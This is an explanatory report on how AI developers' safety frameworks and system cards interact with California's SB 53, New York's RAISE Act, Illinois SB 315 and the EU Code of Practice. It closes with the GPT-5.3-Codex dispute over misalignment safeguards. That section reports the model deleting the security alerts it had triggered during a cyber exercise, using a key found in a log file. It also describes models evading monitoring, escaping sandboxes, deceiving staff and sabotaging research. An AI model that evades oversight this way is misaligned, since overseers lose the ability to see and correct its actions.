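# How frontier safety frameworks, system cards and binding AI regulation interact

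## Safety frameworks, system cards and the laws that refer to them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out how a developer identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. A system card, published when a model is released, describes what that model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and which safeguards it added. Companies began writing both voluntarily. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since based legal duties on these documents, so what a company writes in them now partly determines what the law requires of it.

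### What the documents contain

A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer writes before it knows what its next models will be able to do, applies to all of them and revises from time to time. It is primarily for the company's own staff, who have to follow it, but the company also publishes it so that governments, researchers and customers can see what it has undertaken to do. Frameworks deal with harm on a very large scale, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack unsupervised, and mostly leave aside everyday faults like wrong answers. California's statute calls the document a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as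 a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires specified safeguards. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a developer sets its biology threshold at the point where a model can give someone with no specialist training substantial help in making a known pathogen. For any model that reaches the threshold, the developer commits to adding filters before release that block requests for such help, and to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need in order to copy the model). Staff then test each new model, and the company may release it without these safeguards only if it cannot give that kind of help.

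Applying a word like "substantial" takes a good deal of judgement. The company chooses the word, and its own staff usually decide whether a test result meets it. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in July 2025 that companies had almost universally failed to define what level of risk they would accept, which left them free to decide at release. None of the legal duties described below applied then.

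A system card, which some companies call a model card, covers one release. The developer publishes it with the model for customers deciding how to use it, researchers comparing it with other models and, increasingly, regulators. In the biology example, the company would use the card to report how the model did in the tests, whether staff judged that it had crossed the threshold and what filters they added. Outsiders who want to know whether a company kept to its framework start with the card, because most testing happens inside the company.

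In the three states, a developer must produce a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts as this report in all three states if it contains the required information. The EU's counterpart is the Model Report, which developers send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Model Report is separate from the system card and may never be made public.

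### From company practice to statute

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, one of the earliest safety frameworks, in 2023. The practice spread in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

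Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company would keep risks within those thresholds, and set out what it would do if a model reached or passed them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

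Under that promise, each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could later change its approach as long as it explained the change in public. No regulator could penalise a company that fell short. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, correctly expected the commitments to help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

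The EU came first, though indirectly. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is fairly vague about how providers should do this, and the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 fills in the detail. According to CSET, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) centres on two documents. The first is a framework, in which the provider must set in advance the levels of risk it will accept. The second is a Model Report for each model, in which the provider justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Signatories must give the Model Report to the AI Office before they place the model on the market, according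 to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the code is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had joined the Seoul commitments, announced that it would not sign.

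In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53, and called for a more evidence-based approach. An expert working group followed, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), SB 53 would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. In the bill's findings, the legislature credited the major developers with voluntarily making frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 in effect makes the leading companies' practice compulsory for all large developers.

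New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law, but the original version differed more. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), published while the bill was waiting for the governor, pointed out that California had no equivalent standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' briefings. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that follows California's statute almost clause by clause, including the finding about voluntary frameworks.

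Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its legislature approved SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, or on 7 July by one law firm's account. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template, to which Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. California's SB 1047 had included both audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but legislators left both out of SB 53. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audits.

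Legislators had copied the companies' documents, and by then a company was also writing documents to match the legislation. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework that it had designed to fit the three states' requirements, according to a later briefing on Mondaq (2026).

### The four regimes side by side

The state laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Only these developers must publish a framework. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a shorter transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The table shows the duties of a large developer, and its EU row describes a provider that has signed the Code.

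| Regime | Documents | Who receives them | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Safety framework; Model Report for each model; reports of serious incidents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries of the framework and Model Reports only in limited cases | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones |
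| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The public, for the framework and transparency report; the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), for the rest | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on the company's identity and ownership | The public, for the framework and transparency report; a new office in the Department of Financial Services, for the rest | 1 January 2027 |
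| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit report | The public, for the framework, transparency report and redacted audit report; the state emergency management agency, for the rest and for the audit report; the Attorney General, for incident and audit reports | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit; no separate date for the other duties |

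"Internal use" in the table means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. The summaries matter because the public has no other source of information about such use, but all three states keep them confidential.

New models had to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information or ordering a recall until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

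Published summaries of the Illinois act give conflicting dates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets start dates for only three of the developer's duties. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, and must publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act gives no start date for its provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements, incident reports and whistleblowers.

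National Law Review (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2028 for transparency reports and incident reports, and 1 January 2027 for the ban on false statements, although the Illinois act treats all three alike. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the whole act, with certain obligations phased in a year later. That reading fits the text better, because the legislators specified a 2028 start only for the framework and the audit.

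Throughout 2027, Illinois will require a large developer that releases a model to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but will not yet require it to have a framework. This gap is probably harmless, because California already requires the same companies to have one and New York will from 1 January 2027.

### How the documents and the law fit together

A developer makes a promise in its framework, reports in its system card whether it kept the promise, and is legally accountable for both. In the invented biology example, the company has promised filters for any model that crosses the threshold, and its tests show that a new model does. If the company releases the model without the filters, it breaks its own framework, and SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish that framework. If it also claims in the system card that the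 filters are in place, it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, which SB 53 forbids separately. New York and Illinois have the same two rules. A signatory of the EU Code would have to explain to the AI Office, in its Model Report, why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

All of this depends on what the company chose to promise. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, several of which also appear in the Seoul commitments: thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. But the statute only requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, and does not set thresholds or prescribe safeguards. A company can therefore set a very high biology threshold, or attach weak filters to it, and still comply fully with its framework.

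SB 53's list of required framework topics omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the companies' promise not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The statute instead requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and mitigations as part of the decision to deploy, and a developer could describe a review that never stops a release. Holding a model back therefore remains voluntary in California unless the company writes that promise into its own framework. The same is true in Illinois, whose list of topics is nearly identical. New York's list matches too, though its act requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The EU Code goes further, since a signatory should release a model only once every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, although the provider decides what level is acceptable.

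The Code is voluntary, so a company may decline to sign it, as Meta did. The AI Act still binds that company, which must then show by other means that it meets its duties. To encourage signing, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The states also give developers much discretion over outside testing of their models. A framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins call a self-described policy commitment rather than a mandate to audit. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to have an auditor check their compliance with the act's provisions on frameworks and reports, but this does not involve testing whether a model is dangerous.

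Much of a system card's content is also voluntary. The state laws require a large developer to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Full test results, descriptions of method and findings on lesser risks go beyond that minimum. All three statutes let a developer publish the required items inside a longer document, and the California and Illinois statutes encourage, but do not require, disclosure that matches or exceeds industry best practice.

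## How a company's own safety framework becomes a legal duty

California makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. Under section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that applies to its frontier models. The statute does not define these verbs, but they plainly mean different things. For example, a developer that sets up a release committee because its framework calls for one has implemented that part of the framework, but it fails to comply if it then releases a model without consulting the committee.

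The enacted text requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, and section 22757.15 makes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" liable to a civil penalty. The words "comply with" are easy to miss because they are not in the summary that opens the bill. That summary, which is not law, was written by the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, and lists only a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework.

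### The ten topics

The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics. Four follow a model from testing to release: setting and assessing capability thresholds, applying mitigations based on the results, reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company, and using third parties to check the risks and mitigations. Four more concern the company itself: its internal governance, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to critical safety incidents, and its handling of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The last two are how the framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and how the developer revises it.

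A company would break the law if its framework left out a required topic, since the penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant document". But two bland sentences on the topic would probably be enough, because the statute sets no standard for how detailed or good the description must be.

In the part of its framework that covers revision, a developer must explain how it decides that it has modified a model substantially enough to require a new public transparency report. The developer's own definition therefore helps determine when a separate legal duty arises.

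Developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The duty to comply presumably covers the redacted passages too, but only someone with access to the full text could check whether the developer had followed them.

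New York and Illinois have copied California's requirement that companies follow their frameworks, but their laws differ in ways that may matter more in practice than the wording suggests. The two bland sentences that would probably satisfy California could fall short in New York, which requires each topic to be described "in detail". Illinois doesn't require that detail, but its yearly audits give the state a way to find out whether a company followed its framework. In California and New York, officials will mostly have to learn of a breach from the company's own publications, an employee or an investigation.

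### The ban on false statements

SB 53 also forbids two kinds of materially false or misleading statement. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make one about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make one about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Neither rule is limited to the documents that the act requires, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break them just as one in a system card could. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the act for breaking the first rule.

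A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company would probably be protected if it announced that a model was below its biology threshold because a careful test indicated this, and later work showed that the test was faulty. A company that sincerely believed the same thing but had never run the test would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

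This defence applies only to statements. SB 53 has no equivalent for a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake, so the company with the faulty test could avoid liability for a false statement and still be liable for releasing the model without the filters it had promised. That would depend largely on how it had worded the promise. The company broke its promise if it said it would add filters to any model that crosses the threshold, but not if it said it would add them to any model that it determines has crossed the threshold. Lawyers drafting frameworks therefore have a reason to prefer the second wording.

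### The European route

The EU makes a framework binding less directly. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes systemic-risk duties on every provider of the most advanced general-purpose models. The framework comes from the Code of Practice, where Samwald and colleagues present it as a way to meet Article 55.

A signatory commits to write a "state-of-the-art" framework, implement it and keep it up to date. The company must explain in the framework at which points in a model's development it will run extra tests, outline the mitigations it would need at each level of risk, and name who is responsible for managing risk. It must also describe whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. It must forecast when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached, a forecast SB 53 does not require. The company must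 approve the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The Code's most demanding requirements concern acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory must generally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method works. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what the model can do, users may get around the safeguards, and the model may become more capable after the assessment.

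A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add mitigations and reassess the model before going ahead. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's objectives that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission has promised signatories lighter paperwork, and they also know that the AI Office will assess them against the Code, which they have read and accepted.

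The framework commitment also applies to xAI, which signed only the chapter that contains it. xAI has to find its own way of meeting the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance by other means, and the Act does not prescribe a particular document. The simplest option would probably be a framework much like the signatories', with evidence that it controls systemic risk equally well. Meta already publishes a framework, so the extra work is in persuading the Commission that its method is adequate, which a signatory can do largely by pointing to the Code.

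### What each regime controls

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | The developer's approach to ten topics | Minimum content, including measurable risk tiers, safety margins and forecasts |
| Level of acceptable risk | No duty to state one | The signatory chooses it and must justify it |
| Release of a model above that level | Unlawful only if the developer's own framework rules it out | The signatory undertakes not to release it |
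| Who can read the framework | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office in full; the public, at most, in summary |
| Failure to follow the framework | A violation in itself | A breach of the Code, and possible evidence of a breach of Article 55 |

California mostly holds a company to the framework it chose to write. The state's Attorney General can compare the company's conduct with that framework but has little basis for objecting that the framework is too weak. The EU's AI Office can raise that objection, but it does so largely out of public view, and signatories have to publish a summary of their frameworks only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Californian frameworks are published, so researchers and journalists can check them against events.

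However, each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk, so the AI Office has to judge the signatory's reasons without a fixed figure to compare them with.

### One sentence under both regimes

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both regimes in mind, which makes it a good test. The company promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is unacceptably high, unless it first adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk".

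In California, the promise binds OpenAI only because OpenAI made it. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show that the residual risk was unacceptable and that OpenAI released the model without "sufficiently" reducing it. That would be very hard in a borderline case, because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a court would be reluctant to replace that judgement with its own.

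A blatant breach would be easier to prove, since records showing that staff had rated the risk unacceptable and that managers released the model unchanged could be enough. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and noting the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Proving that a document is missing is much easier than proving that a risk was too high, so these procedural promises may constrain the company more than its promise about risk.

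In the EU the same sentence adds almost nothing, since every signatory has already committed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The AI Office would look at how OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The AI Office could ask how OpenAI measures "meaningful". OpenAI says it sets in advance the performance levels that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those levels in the framework.

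The AI Office could press harder on harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to run influence campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code permits criteria other than tiers only for risks it does not name, and it names harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes manipulation among the four risk categories in a sample framework drawn mainly from the Code. OpenAI may still comply with the Code, because its published text only summarizes the framework it keeps for the EU, which the AI Office is entitled to see in full.

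Some of OpenAI's wording leaves California with very little to enforce. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". This describes an approach to third parties, as SB 53 requires, but OpenAI could consult nobody without breaking it. In the EU, a signatory that involved no independent evaluator in its tests would have to justify that in its Model Report.

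OpenAI wrote one document for both regimes, so the rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks, which is a minimum under the Code, is now in a text that California's Attorney General can enforce. The Attorney General should be able to enforce it at least for catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. It is less certain that promises about manipulation are enforceable, because California's definition does not mention manipulation.

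### Which document each company designates

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two safety policies, only one of which is designed for regulators. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control over AI. Anthropic said its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The company has since repeated this distinction on its *Voluntary commitments* web page.

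In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, Anthropic calls the document its voluntary framework and says that it may meet some regulatory requirements but is not designed to meet them all. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's compliance documents instead use California's definition, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

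OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, according to the announcement, and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. According to the newer document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing-power threshold. The newer document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. A court might one day have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework.

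The split leaves some of the companies' more ambitious plans outside the duty to comply. Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the company aims to have independent outsiders review them. It also sets goals for security and safety research in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says these are "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone. If Anthropic missed a roadmap goal, it would not breach SB 53 unless it had made the same promise in its compliance framework.

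SB 53 and the Code also differ on decisions to stop work on a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. SB 53 does not require a company to stop training, but a signatory of the Code undertakes to continue developing a model only while it finds the risks acceptable.

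Calling a document voluntary does not fully exempt it from the law. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic described a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it did not have, it could face a claim for that statement. A plan that it honestly announced and later dropped is different, because the announcement was true when made.

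The Attorney General might also argue that a voluntary policy counts as a framework because of its content, whatever the company calls it. Both companies' older policies fit the statutory definition fairly well. But the statute requires the developer to write "a" framework, and the company can point to the document it wrote for that purpose. The company's reading seems more natural, provided that document covers all ten topics.

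### How specific the frameworks are

If the law enforces a company's own framework, the company's legal duties depend largely on what it commits to in that text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%.

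Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have raised its score by borrowing provisions from the others. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching any measurable condition.

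These are low marks against a standard that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, and they acknowledge that older industries had decades to develop the practices behind it. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%, which is a reason for some caution about that result. The study measures whether a commitment is present, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high, and one with excellent practices but a thin document would score badly.

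That last limitation matters less than usual under SB 53, because the document is also what California enforces. Discretionary wording such as "may consider" earned lower scores than a firm "will", and it would also give the Attorney General less to enforce. Google DeepMind lost points relative to Meta partly for this reason. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, so a company can evidently do better than another on its framework's text but worse on its broader safety record.

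The two highest scores in the study went to Anthropic and OpenAI documents that the companies do not now designate as their frameworks under California law. Anthropic's compliance framework was available, but the researchers assessed the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework at the time of the assessment.

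### Does legal force reward vague promises?

One argument against California's design is that it penalises companies for making precise commitments. A company that promises to run a specific test before every release is liable if it skips one, while a company that promises to test "as appropriate" can skip the same test without consequences. Companies know this when they write their frameworks, so the law should make frameworks vaguer over time, and careful companies that write precise ones will be the first to get into trouble. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they regard that exposure as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

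The separate compliance documents fit this prediction. Once the law attached penalties to a framework, Anthropic and then OpenAI wrote a new one to comply and kept the older policy separate. The judgement that Anthropic's voluntary policy was more comprehensive than its compliance framework also fits the prediction, as does OpenAI's careful wording, "may solicit".

But companies wrote most of the texts in the SaferAI study before SB 53 took effect, and they were already vague, with a median of 18%. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month before Governor Newsom signed the law. Companies have many reasons to avoid precision even without the threat of a fine, including uncertainty about what their next models will do. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an innocent explanation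 for writing a second document. The legal definitions differ from their own, and a compliance text has to cover topics that their policies did not.

The fine is a weak incentive because it cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more to them, but they already faced both to some extent before the law.

The better reply to the argument is that a modest promise a company must keep may protect the public better than a precise, ambitious one it can break without legal penalty. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and no regulator could act on that. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law would make companies keep the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It later argued that the law would prevent them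 from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition grew.

This reply is persuasive for practices that the leading companies already follow, because a company gains little by refusing to promise what it does anyway. It is weaker for the decisions that matter most, such as whether to delay a valuable model on uncertain evidence. A company will want to keep its options open on those decisions, and SB 53 lets it do so. The split into two documents helps a little, because a company can state high ambitions in public without becoming legally liable for each one. Critics can still criticize the company for falling short of them, but they cannot take the matter to the Attorney General.

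Companies therefore have an incentive to be vague, but there is not yet good evidence that it has changed what they write. A fair test would compare successive versions of the same compliance framework, particularly before and after a first enforcement action. A framework's wording has already mattered in one public dispute, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

Lawmakers can weaken a company's incentive to escape liability by promising less if they set minimum content for frameworks. New York does this to a small extent with the words "in detail", and the EU goes much further with its measurable tiers. The EU's approach depends on a regulator that is willing to reject a framework. An obvious place for the AI Office to start is OpenAI's public text on manipulation, which has no tiers for that risk even though the Code names it.

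## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over the wording of a framework

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had put the model in its "High" category for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not shown the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework attached to that category. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

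The allegation concerned the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework in February, so the Preparedness Framework was the natural candidate for its framework under SB 53. In its reply, OpenAI addressed what the document required and did not dispute that it was binding.

### The disputed wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for the capability threshold, the risk and the safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column requires security controls, safeguards against misuse "for external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but it does not mention autonomy.

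OpenAI mentions autonomy in the risk column, which describes two dangers. The first is that attackers could use the model to automate and multiply cyberattacks. The second, which arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring or out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) could leave the company unable to manage any other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

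OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. Readers could take it to require misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI's "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are required only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

| | Framework's text | OpenAI's reading in the system card | Midas Project's reading |
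|---|---|---|---|
| What makes misalignment safeguards due | High cyber capability, for large-scale internal deployment | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy | High cyber capability |
| Role of autonomy | Part of the description of the risk | A condition for the safeguards | Not a condition |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Does not mention the model | Safeguards not due, because OpenAI has no evidence of long-range autonomy | Safeguards due, and OpenAI has not shown them |

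### Testing the readings against the text

The wording of the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI included other conditions in that column, such as "for external deployment", and could have added long-range autonomy to the same line. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz (2026) came to the same conclusion in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. In April 2025, before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

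An appendix to the framework gives the Midas Project a stronger argument. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model. Two of them are that OpenAI's oversight would catch harmful actions and that the model has no access to the means of causing harm. Another is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI can therefore satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, this claim would be useless, because the requirement would apply only to models that have long-range autonomy.

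OpenAI can answer that it calls the appendix illustrative and that the framework ties safeguards to specific risks. Staff first work out how a harm could occur, then choose safeguards to address it. The only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row involves long-range autonomy, so a model without it arguably doesn't need the misalignment safeguards. The column heading also uses the term "guidelines" for the safeguards, though the line on misalignment begins with "Require".

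Another table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, partly supports each side. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capability in any of the main categories. Taken literally, this would cover GPT-5.3-Codex twice, since OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology. But the main table requires no misalignment safeguards for High capability in biology, so the entry more likely describes what OpenAI does when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. That reading supports OpenAI's view that the safeguards depend on both, but it also means that the separate line in the cybersecurity row adds little unless it applies to models without long-range autonomy.

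The Midas Project's reading is better, mainly because of the appendix. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, and the text is less clear than Calvin and Mowshowitz suggest, because interpreting it takes so much cross-referencing.

### What OpenAI could show about autonomy

Under either reading, much depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have complied by showing that the model lacked this capability, while OpenAI's own reading required safeguards only if the model had it. In practice, the two readings differ when nobody knows whether the model has the capability.

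In February nobody knew with much confidence whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

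Other results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks that OpenAI set it, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then completed the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition is also demanding, since it includes manipulating people when an attack requires it.

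This evidence leaves the question open. That may be enough on OpenAI's reading, but the appendix specifies tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously", and proxies do not show that.

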